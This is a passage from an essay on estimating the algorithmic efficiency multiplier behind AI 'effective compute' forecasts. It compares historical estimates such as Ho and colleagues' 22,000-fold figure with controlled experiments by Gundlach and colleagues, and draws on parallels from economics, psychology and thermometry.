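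The critique applies only partly to AI. Economists measure output and capital in money, and a bookkeeping rule connects the two. No such rule connects the operations in a training run with the model's loss on a test text, so the scaling law of a single method could have failed to fit. The humbug problem returns when each model gets its own multiplier, because the multiplier then makes up whatever difference is left, as Shaikh's year-by-year A did. AI researchers can also train an old method again with more compute, at least up to the size they can afford, whereas economists can't rerun the economy of 1909 with the machines of 1949.

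### Psychology: a reinforcer has to work somewhere else

Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which in its later form holds that animals repeat behaviour that leads to reinforcement. Psychologists then defined a reinforcer as anything that strengthens the behaviour it follows. Critics noticed that this made the law true by definition. If a rat doesn't press a lever more often after receiving food pellets, the pellets simply don't count as a reinforcer, so no result can contradict the law.

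Paul Meehl answered in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950). He kept the definition but added the empirical claim that reinforcers are "trans-situational". If pellets strengthen lever-pressing, a psychologist can predict that they will also strengthen turning left in a maze or pulling a chain. This prediction can fail, because the maze and chain trials played no part in identifying pellets as a reinforcer. If pellets strengthened only lever-pressing, calling them a reinforcer would just redescribe what happened with the lever.

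The claim turned out to be too simple. In 1962 David Premack reported that thirsty rats would run more when running gave them access to water, as expected. But rats that had plenty of water and little chance to run would drink more when drinking gave them access to a running wheel. Whether water or running was the reinforcer depended on what the animal had been short of. Premack's rule that the activity an animal would choose more often when free to do either will reinforce the other covered both cases. A psychologist can observe the animal's free choices before the experiment starts, so this version doesn't rely on the result it predicts.

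Meehl's transfer test gave the law of effect some content, and failures to transfer showed psychologists where they had to restrict the law. The same test applies to an efficiency multiplier that researchers worked out from prediction loss and want to use for coding or mathematics. A single failure would limit the tasks for which a forecaster could use the multiplier, but would not make it meaningless.

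### Physics: instruments of one type have to agree

The problem is clearest with thermometers. A mercury thermometer shows temperature correctly if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, a physicist would have to compare the mercury's volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer that already works. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Measuring one quantity through another requires a law connecting them, and testing that law requires already knowing both quantities.

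The problem mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Makers marked 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled and divided the space between into equal parts, so each thermometer was right by its own definition of temperature. But when a mercury thermometer showed 50, one filled with alcohol showed about 44, and one filled with water about 26.

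In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer fluid by mixing water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should end up at 50, and mercury thermometers came closest to that reading. However, the calculation assumes that warming water by a degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. De Luc couldn't check that without a thermometer he already knew to be accurate, so he had replaced one untested assumption with another.

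Henri Victor Regnault, working in France in the 1840s, looked for a way to test thermometers that needed no theory of heat. He reasoned that a body can have only one temperature at a time, so two thermometers of the same type must give the same reading in the same place. If they don't, that type cannot be measuring temperature correctly, whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because their readings depended on the kind of glass in the tube. Air thermometers agreed closely with one another even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he chose air.

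Passing the test does not prove that an instrument is right, because thermometers of one type could all share the same error. A maker who used only one kind of glass would have found that mercury thermometers agreed well. Regnault varied the glass and the density because neither should affect the reading of a working instrument. Physicists got a better reason to trust air only later, when William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) defined temperature without reference to any particular substance and, with James Joule, measured how far real gases departed from that ideal.

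Chang argues more broadly that physicists could make progress without a secure foundation. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, used it to build crude instruments, and then trusted the instruments over the feeling when the two conflicted. Each standard helped them build a better one that could correct it.

For effective compute, Regnault's test means that two estimates of the same multiplier should agree when they are made by the same procedure from different sets of models. Researchers can check this using the record of past models, without knowing the true multiplier. They would need sets that don't share the same errors, since two estimates that rely on the same wrong guess about a company's training compute will agree, just as thermometers with identical glass tubes do.

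### What to make of a failed prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The physicist Pierre Duhem had explained in 1906 why this standard is hard to apply. A physicist who tests a hypothesis also relies on the instruments, on other laws and on the belief that nothing else is interfering, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the hypothesis or one of these is wrong. A forecaster has the same problem when a model misses its predicted score.

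Popper knew that anyone can rescue a theory by changing one of its supporting assumptions. He proposed that scientists accept a new assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute. Banning all such changes would be too strict, as the discovery of Neptune shows. In the nineteenth century Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also drifted, and Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the drift without an extra planet.

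Imre Lakatos's 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* drew a criterion from this kind of history. He judged a series of theories instead of a single one. In a research programme, scientists keep a hard core of claims fixed and, when predictions fail, revise a "protective belt" of assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if each revision predicts something new and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only accommodate existing observations. Newtonian astronomy passed this test with the prediction of Neptune. Le Verrier's later prediction of Vulcan was also new, but it failed.

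In compute-based forecasting, the hard core is the claim that capability follows effective compute. The protective belt includes the multiplier's growth rate, the requirement for the milestone and the choice of yardstick. The invented model in the previous section was predicted to score 170 but scored 163. One forecaster replies that its multiplier must have been lower than expected and leaves the multiplier's growth next year open, which fits the score but gives no other prediction.

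Another forecaster replies that the laboratory had cut its experimental compute that year, and that a multiplier grows only as fast as experiments allow. If so, a rival that kept its experiments going should have scored about 170 on the same budget, and the first laboratory should speed up again once it restores its experiments. Both predictions concern models that were not used to revise the theory, so they could turn out to be false. The forecaster can therefore reasonably keep the theory for now, even though the original prediction was wrong.

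Lakatos set no limit on how long a programme may degenerate before scientists should give it up, and he accepted that one in decline can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, nobody can use the criterion to decide what to do. This objection is weaker for forecasts than for theories of planetary motion, because forecasts come with dates. A forecaster who revises the multiplier's growth rate can also name the year by which the new rate should be evident and the score that would count against it.

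## Efficiency estimates from the record of past models

Most forecasters who use one growth rate for the efficiency multiplier derive it from existing models. For each model, researchers need an estimate of the training compute, a measure of performance and a release date. They then calculate the rate in one of two ways.

### Fixed levels and joint fits

The simpler method fixes a level of performance, then finds the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. Researchers plot the logarithm of these models' compute against release date and fit a straight line. In an invented example, a model reaches a score of 150 with 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2023, another with 3 × 10²⁴ a year later, and a third with 10²⁴ in January 2025. The compute needed has fallen tenfold in two years, so the multiplier has grown about 3.2-fold a year.

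Hernandez and Brown could apply this method carefully because they trained most of the networks themselves. Researchers who rely on published language models have to count all the compute the developers used, though the training method may have needed less. Few models get exactly the same score, so these researchers also have to group models within a range of scores, which treats a model near the top of the range as no better than one near the bottom.

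The alternative is to fit performance, compute and date together. In its simplest form the equation is

C = k · ln T + b

where k measures how much performance improves with training compute, and b is higher for better algorithms. Suppose k is 0.2 and b rises by 0.3 in a year. A developer could then cut ln T by 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 and still reach the same score, so the multiplier has grown by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. If k were 0.15, the same rise in b would mean a factor of 7.4. The result is very sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent.

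Fitting compute and date jointly uses more of the data, but the two have risen almost together, so only exceptions, such as small new models and large old ones, help to separate their effects.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from a joint fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own evaluations, and about 231 of these had all the necessary information. They measured performance by prediction loss on three standard text collections, two drawn from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank.

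They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and let algorithmic progress make both go further each year:

L = c₁ / (N·e^(pt))^α + c₂ / (D·e^(qt))^β

Here t is time in years, c₁ and c₂ are constants for each text collection, and p and q are the growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. Since training compute is about 6ND, the multiplier grows at the rate p + q.

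The fit estimates β and the product βq, and dividing βq by β gives q. This is 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.9 for data and 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.06 for parameters. The two values add up to 0.96, which means that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues also refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data and got a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median, the compute needed falls about 2.7-fold a year.

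The total is more reliable than either yearly term alone. Neither term's difference from zero was statistically significant, because resamples that gave a high value for one gave a low value for the other.

Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better algorithms had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive and noted that their data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. To observe a 22,000-fold gain directly, someone in 2014 would have had to use 22,000 times as much compute as a 2023 model needed for the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to reconstruct the figure from controlled training runs.

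### Faster estimates from newer models

Later estimates use broader measures of performance than prediction loss, and most are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures performance by METR's time horizon and, as a by-product of its forecasting model, gives an efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year. It estimates the effect of compute from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share training methods.

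*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does something similar with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. Across three families of four Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the models that set new capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year. The estimate ranges from 1 to 50 depending on the family. A separate calculation used the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the highest scores, and gave about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

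The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher applied the fixed-level method to models from 2023 to 2025, measuring capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. Scher calculated a rate for each level of the index. The median was 16-fold a year, and a mean weighted by Scher's judgment was almost 60-fold. For the following year, Scher expected 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

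Ho reviewed these estimates in the essay for Epoch AI and found that their error bars together stretched from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess was 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, after allowing for post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Ho warned that this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yardstick | Growth of the multiplier per year | Interval |
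|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction loss | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Artificial Analysis index | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI review | Judgment from all of these | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The intervals don't all mean the same thing. The last two are 80 per cent intervals for a personal judgment, and the interval for the time horizon estimate comes from Ho's review. The review also recalculates the first interval with updated data, which widens it to between 1.5 and 64.

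These differences have a large effect on forecasts. The hypothetical milestone in the first section required a thousandfold increase in effective compute. With training compute fixed, a multiplier that grows 2.7-fold a year would reach it in about seven years, while one that grows 57-fold a year would reach it in less than two.

### The choice of level

Some of the spread comes from the level of performance researchers hold fixed. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet had halved. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, which is close to what AlexNet achieved with a single guess per photograph. It was 6.7 months at 80 per cent, 5.4 months at 84 per cent, and only 0.67 months at 88 per cent, which is slightly above the best models they cite that used no extra data.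 The annual efficiency gain was therefore about threefold at 60 per cent accuracy and about 250,000-fold at 88 per cent.

Early methods can reach an easy level with more compute, but a hard level may lie where their curves flatten out, as in the second section's example. In that case, the fixed-level method attributes almost all of the progress to algorithms.

Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months, while Erdil and Besiroglu's joint fit gave about 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25. The choice of accuracy level also helps explain this difference, because Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy, which is an easy level. Their re-implementation of the old networks with modern software libraries may also have contributed, by making the old methods look more efficient than they were at the time.

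Estimates for language models also depend on the performance level chosen, though less strongly. When Ho and colleagues checked their result with the fixed-level method, the halving time was 14.9 months for models as good as Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2's level and 6.9 months for Gopher's. They preferred the joint fit partly because of this variation.

### When laboratories have different algorithms

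The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted makes algorithmic efficiency depend only on the date, which amounts to assuming that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* how this can bias the estimates. Laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after they have seen how good their algorithms are, for instance in small experiments. A fit that ignores differences in algorithms will therefore attribute some of their effect to data, or underestimate the effect of data.

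If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, their low losses come from both. The fit attributes them to data alone, so β comes out too high. The growth rate of data efficiency is the yearly term divided by β, so the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. The opposite happens if a laboratory with better algorithms leads the market with a modest dataset and a weaker rival tries to catch up by using far more data. Data then looks less useful than it is, so β is too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

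To see how large the error might be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates and simulated losses with data efficiency growing 45 per cent a year. The estimated growth rate was 16.5 per cent a year when the correlation between the size of a laboratory's dataset and the quality of its algorithms was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautioned that these numbers depend on how much the laboratories differ, which nobody has measured.

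There is some evidence that the actual error overstates progress. In controlled experiments, where the algorithms stay fixed and this kind of selection can't occur, β is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Whitfill concluded, as a first pass, that they had overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. If that held for the whole estimate, the halving time would be about six years instead of 8.4 months, and better algorithms would add only about 12 per cent a year to effective compute.

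The gap between the two values of β could have other causes, as Whitfill acknowledged. Ho and colleagues had noticed it themselves. About 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In that range the curve from the experiments and the much flatter curve of Kaplan and colleagues have similar slopes, so the two are hard to distinguish with these data. The ninefold correction is therefore not established, though it should be taken seriously. In the later review, Ho called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

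Estimating k from families of models avoids part of the problem, because the models in a family have the same algorithms. But the whole estimate then depends on a few families. The value of k was 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which lead to rates of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* doesn't explain the low value for Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 models of all sizes trained on the same text, so their k reflects the effect of adding parameters without adding data. The slope may be different for developers who increase both.

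### Too few models

With so few data points, choices that shouldn't matter much can change the estimate. From one set of capability scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets efficiency gains of about 6-fold a year using slopes estimated within model families, and 2.7-fold using a single slope estimated from all models. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20-fold. The fixed-level method gives anywhere from 2-fold to 400-fold depending on the band of scores, with a median of about 10-fold, and each band contains 6 to 12 models.

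A single unusual model can set the trend for a whole capability level. One level in Scher's analysis implied efficiency progress of about 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. That gap of about an order of magnitude reflects differences between the two models rather than a week of efficiency progress. The trend is still steep without Grok 3, and the median of 16-fold is less sensitive to such cases than the weighted mean.

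Despite these problems, the Epoch AI review argues that progress of several times a year is probably real, because different methods keep finding it. But the methods are less independent than this suggests. Scher took the compute figures from Epoch AI's database, and Epoch AI researchers also led the Rosetta Stone paper, so an error in those figures would affect both. Ho and colleagues used reported parameter counts and dataset sizes instead, so their estimate is a separate check, though it covers older models and has the weakness that Whitfill identified.

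Comparing models directly avoids some of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though both were trained with about the same compute. Combined with how other GPT models improved with compute, this implies that efficiency rose 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

### What the multiplier absorbs

All of these methods attribute to algorithms any improvement that the compute figures don't explain. As with Solow's residual, this remainder includes much that has little to do with algorithms.

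Better training data probably accounts for the largest share of the efficiency gains. Ho and colleagues said that their equation can't distinguish cleaner text from a method that learns more from the same text. Growth of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The Epoch AI review finds it hard to attribute this gain to architecture, since the two models are not very different, and suggests that most of it came from data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Better data is legitimate software progress, but a forecaster who expects more researchers to produce more new algorithms should know how much of the past rate came from buying better data.

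Distillation is harder to defend as part of the multiplier, because researchers usually leave out the compute that trained the larger model. On the invented curve C = 10·log₁₀(T) − 100, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP scores 160. Suppose a student trained on its outputs with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 159, where direct training would have reached 150. The student's multiplier is about 8. Including the teacher's compute would raise the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lower the multiplier to about 0.7.

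Now the developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a student instead. A multiplier of 8 implies a score of 169, but the student is learning to imitate a model that scores 160, so it probably won't score much higher.

This especially affects the fixed-level method, because it looks for the model that used the least training compute at each level, and distilled models often use the least. MIRI's title calls what Scher measured "catch-up" progress, which is the downward factor from the second section.

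Leaving out distilled models is difficult because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes the known distilled models from its main estimate. Including them, along with another family of models, only lowers the estimate from about 6-fold to about 5-fold. The change may be small because distillation matters little to the estimate, or because some of the models in the main estimate were also distilled.

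Ho and colleagues excluded gains from post-training, which their measure, prediction loss, would mostly miss anyway. The later estimates use benchmark scores, which include these gains, but developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes. A model that improves through a large amount of uncounted compute therefore looks more efficient than it is. According to the review, individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have, and early reasoning models gained about 10-fold on benchmarks of science and mathematics questions.

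Reasoning models also use more compute per answer. When a model has scores from several evaluation settings, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the best one, which for a reasoning model usually comes from the setting that lets it think longest. Longer thinking doesn't change the model's training compute, so the extra score raises its efficiency multiplier. A buyer who pays per answer would see this as a higher price rather than an efficiency gain.

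The multiplier also rises if developers tune their models to the benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper tests for this by comparing capability scores based on benchmarks that leading laboratories report with scores based on benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, while the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, so the result isn't clear evidence of tuning. But the test used only 19 benchmarks, too few to detect a small effect.

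Even prediction loss has a similar problem. Models can now take more preceding text into account, which makes the next word easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that longer contexts could have reduced loss each year by 10 to 60 per cent as much as algorithmic progress did. Whether this counts as algorithmic progress depends partly on the definition, because researchers had to invent methods to make long contexts practical.

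### Which assumptions the record can test

The joint fits replace a free multiplier for each model with a few shared growth rates, so the data could have contradicted them. Ho and colleagues also tested their equation by removing one model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the removed model's loss. Their preferred version explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the removed models' losses. This answers the complaint about fitting and testing on the same data, but the removed models came from the same years as the others, which makes the test easier than predicting the next year's models.

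But good predictions of loss didn't settle the value of the multiplier. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that predicted best gave halving times with a combined 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to gains of 256-fold to 1.6-fold a year. All ten predict the losses well because compute and algorithms improved together over the period, so a version can attribute more of the progress to one and less to the other and still fit. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that the two together explain performance than it is for any particular division between them, and forecasting what happens when compute stops growing requires that division.

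The data also can't show whether the multiplier is the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the slopes of the scaling law change over time, and these predicted almost as well as their preferred version. However, they calculated that dividing compute better between model size and data reduces the compute needed 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for one the size of Google's PaLM. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that a constant multiplier is an assumption, because there are too few leading models at very different levels of compute to test it.

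A similar comparison weakly supports the view that the multiplier is the same on every task. Giving each of the three text collections its own rate of progress did not meaningfully improve the predictions. The support is weak because predicting Wikipedia articles and predicting other edited prose are nearly the same task.

To test whether the multiplier grew smoothly, Ho and colleagues let its growth rate change at the start of a chosen year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the difference was slight for the other years they tried. They concluded that they had too little data to detect a modest change of pace. The record of past models can't show whether separate gains multiply together, because each published model includes all of its improvements at once.

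Regnault's test gives the clearest result. The same procedure should return the same multiplier for all three families of Llama models, but its estimates ranged from 4-fold to 20-fold a year. The confidence intervals overlap, so the three estimates are not strictly inconsistent. But a three-year forecast would be a 64-fold gain at the lowest rate and an 8,000-fold gain at the highest.

### When the compute is unknown

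All of these estimates require knowing the training compute. Outsiders can estimate it in two ways, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe. They can count the operations, which requires knowing the model's design and the amount of training data. Or they can multiply the training time by the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieves, often assumed to be 0.3. Developers do not publish training compute for the closed models at the frontier in 2026, and they rarely publish enough information to use either method with confidence.

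An error in the compute estimate causes an error in the multiplier. If a model's true compute is 10²⁶ FLOP and an outsider guesses 3 × 10²⁶, the calculated multiplier will be a third of the correct value. The problem is worse if the outsider based the guess partly on the model's performance, because the score then influences both factors. For a closed model, researchers can calculate effective compute from the score, but they have no independent measurement of T or A.

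Missing compute figures also distort the rates estimated from the remaining models. If the first model to reach some level is closed, the fixed-level method has to start from a later model whose compute is public. Progress then looks faster than it was if that later model was unusually inefficient, and slower if it was unusually efficient. The public record doesn't show which is more common.

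## Efficiency measured in controlled training experiments

Developers improved their algorithms and increased their compute at the same time, so past models are poor evidence of how much each contributed. A researcher with a few chips can separate the two by training models with an old method and a new one, on the same text and with several amounts of compute. Researchers can count the operations themselves and tune both methods with equal care, so they don't have to estimate a company's compute or adjust for its skill.

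The approach still relies on performance, but that of the experimental runs, not of the model that a forecaster later wants to explain. Hernandez and Brown measured image networks this way, at one level of accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues did the same for language models at a range of sizes, to find out which inventions account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from published models.

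### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues swapped single components of a small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, for older or rival ones, a procedure called ablation. After each swap they tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, because a badly chosen learning rate makes a method look worse than it is. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

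| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, with one step size for all | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, the function that each unit applies | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | LayerNorm | 1.09 times |
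| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Other common schedules | under 1.05 times |

None of these changes doubles efficiency by itself, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but they measured a factor of 1.33. When the move from LSTMs to Transformers is included, the measured factor is 7.9 and the predicted one is 21.7, as mentioned in the second section.

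Their explanation is that the parts of a system depend on one another. A modern car with the engine of a Model T might run worse than the original Model T, so swapping the engine alone exaggerates how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted through many runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead, they got 2.7 and 5.9.

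They did not test some other important inventions, and took estimates for these from the literature. Mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only part of the network, might cut the compute needed by a factor of 2, better data by a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by a factor of 1.6. Even if all of these multiplied with the measured 7.9, the total would be about 76, roughly 290 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000.

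### Two curves with different slopes

The ablations measured gains at one small scale. To see whether the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained families of LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, each on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. Estimated at six operations per parameter per token, the largest runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The reliability of such a comparison depends on how well the older method is tuned. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes for every family. They used one-layer LSTMs because those beat two-layer LSTMs at every size. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, although earlier researchers had recommended it for LSTMs. In a test on a small LSTM, turning it off lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

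They then subtracted a floor of 1.9, their estimate of the loss that would remain for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable. For each family they fitted a power law to the loss above the floor, written ℓ here:

Old method: ℓ = a₀ · T^(−α₀)

New method: ℓ = a₁ · T^(−α₁)

The exponent α is the slope, or how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Let the old method spend T operations. By the definition of the multiplier, the new method reaches the same loss with T / f(T) operations, so

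a₀ · T^(−α₀) = a₁ · (T / f(T))^(−α₁)

Solving for f gives

f(T) = (a₀ / a₁)^(1/α₁) · T^(1 − α₀/α₁)

If the two slopes are equal, the exponent on T is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale, as most forecasters assume. If the new method has the steeper slope, the exponent is positive and the multiplier grows without limit as compute increases, even if nobody invents anything new.

The fitted values were a₀ = 39.7 and α₀ = 0.067 for the LSTM, and a₁ = 86.2 and α₁ = 0.093 for the modern Transformer. They give

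f(T) ≈ 0.00024 · T^0.28

so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, which is the loss of 5.3 from the ablations, Gundlach and colleagues report a multiplier of 7.9. At 2.5 above the floor it is 29. (The rounded values in the formula give about 7 and 25.) The same two methods therefore have two multipliers that differ almost fourfold, within the range of compute that the experiments covered.

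On these fits the two methods tie at around 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM would do better. This point is outside the range of the fits, so its exact value means little, but it illustrates how a researcher who tests ideas only in tiny runs could reject one that would be far better at scale.

The results for the smaller inventions were different. Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW improved at about the same rate, so the gain from AdamW looks constant. The Retro Transformer's slope was 0.089 against 0.093 for the modern Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as almost no difference. That small difference would still raise the gain by about another 70 per cent if it held over five more powers of ten of compute.

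### Reconstructing the 22,000-fold estimate

To compare their results with the historical estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Changes treated as constant, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
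| Total (from unrounded figures) | 3,360 |

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold gain instead of measuring it. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues as correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues, which put most of any extra compute into a larger model. The two recipes perform about equally in part of the range that Kaplan's group tested and then diverge, so this gain also depends on scale. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that, for many models, nobody knows whether they did.

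The switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the better division of compute account for 88 per cent of the total efficiency gain, measured in logarithms so that the gains add. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the progress of the period produced a gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have given hardware in ten years. Small developers therefore gained much less from the same inventions than large ones did.

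The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small inventions or errors in the slopes could explain the gap. But their total is too uncertain to confirm the historical estimate, because it depends on extrapolating the Transformer curve to compute five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further. The published coefficients match the 2023 figures only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the Transformer's budget, in which case an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 model. That is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond any LSTM in the experiments.

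Extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's slopes by 25 per cent in each direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though this also changes the losses in the range they had measured. The total differs between versions of the paper too. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930, and commentators who cite other figures are mostly using earlier versions.

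The reconstruction would have agreed just as well with an estimate of 1,000 or 30,000 from the historical record as it does with 22,000. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust than the total, because it held in all of these variations.

### Progress relative to which method

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much the choice of reference algorithm matters. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, invents nothing, and increases the compute 4.1-fold each time, which is the historical rate for notable models. The multiplier grows by 63 per cent a year if measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 if measured against a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token.

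In this example, gains would stop if compute stopped growing. A forecaster who reads the 63 per cent as the rate at which researchers find better algorithms would wrongly expect them to continue.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, thinks this explains much of the rapid progress in the historical record (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, 2026). He argues that even if algorithms had not changed after 2018, Ho and colleagues' method would still have shown progress, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing with compute.

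A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the method makes this mistake, because the data include models from different years trained with similar compute. If the later ones were no better, the fit should show no progress. The commenter acknowledged, though, that the correlation between compute and date makes the results very noisy. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that fits like his tend to assume there is no scale dependence, and he gives considerable weight to the experiments. He says that his numbers and those of Gundlach and colleagues measure somewhat different things, so they can't be compared cleanly.

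The zero growth relative to dense Transformers may be wrong, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts always saves a factor of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two later papers in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates conflict, since a gain that grows with compute should be larger at 10²² FLOP. But if the gain does grow, the developer in the example would show progress against dense Transformers as well. Replacing 2 with 7 in the reconstruction would also raise its total from 3,360 to about 12,000, much closer to 22,000.

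### Did research follow the compute?

The slopes show that past inventions worked better at large scale, but not why. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the usual model, C = A × T, is wrong and offer two ways to understand its failure.

The extreme alternative from the third section is C = min(A, T) × T. If T is 100 and A is 1,000, in arbitrary units, capability is 100 × 100 = 10,000. If researchers raise A to a million, capability stays at 10,000, while the usual model would predict a thousandfold increase. Under this model, researchers already have better algorithms that only a bigger training run can make use of.

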